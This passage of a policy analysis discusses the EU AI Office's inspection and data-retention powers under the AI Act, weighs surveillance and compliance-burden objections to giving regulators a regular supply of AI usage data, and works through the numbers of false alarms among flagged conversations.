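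The AI Office already has some access to company records. Its new powers cover many systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, as well as AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. It can order access to a system, copy records during an inspection and make a company keep data needed to judge compliance. If a company refuses an inspection, the Office can fine it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. An order to keep data would presumably override a zero-data-retention contract, but it could not recover records that the provider had already deleted. These powers let the Office check compliance with the Act, but they do not give it the regular supply of usage data that Stein and colleagues have in mind.

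One objection is that such a supply would become a tool of surveillance. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, politics and legal troubles, and police or intelligence agencies might want those conversations whatever the original reason for collecting them. The AI Office may use information it collects under its new powers only for the purposes of the AI Act, but a later law could change that rule. Sending regulators only totals, not conversations, would be a more reliable protection, but the regulator could not then trace an attacker from one provider to another.

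The burden on companies, the other main objection, also depends on what regulators request. If 50 providers each reported 20 totals a month, a regulator would receive 12,000 numbers a year, which a small team could analyse. If each provider instead sent 1,000 flagged conversations a month, the regulator would have 600,000 a year to review. At the rate in the earlier classifier example, about 594,000 would be false alarms.

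Small companies would find even a short form relatively expensive, and different rules in each country would add to the expense. The EU justified the AI Omnibus partly by saying that compliance had proved more burdensome than expected. A shared format would avoid some duplicate work, so the European Commission (2025) tries to align its incident reports with the OECD's reporting framework for AI in its draft guidance on Article 73. Voluntary reporting would be cheaper still, but participants in NIST's workshops saw little reason for companies to volunteer such information.
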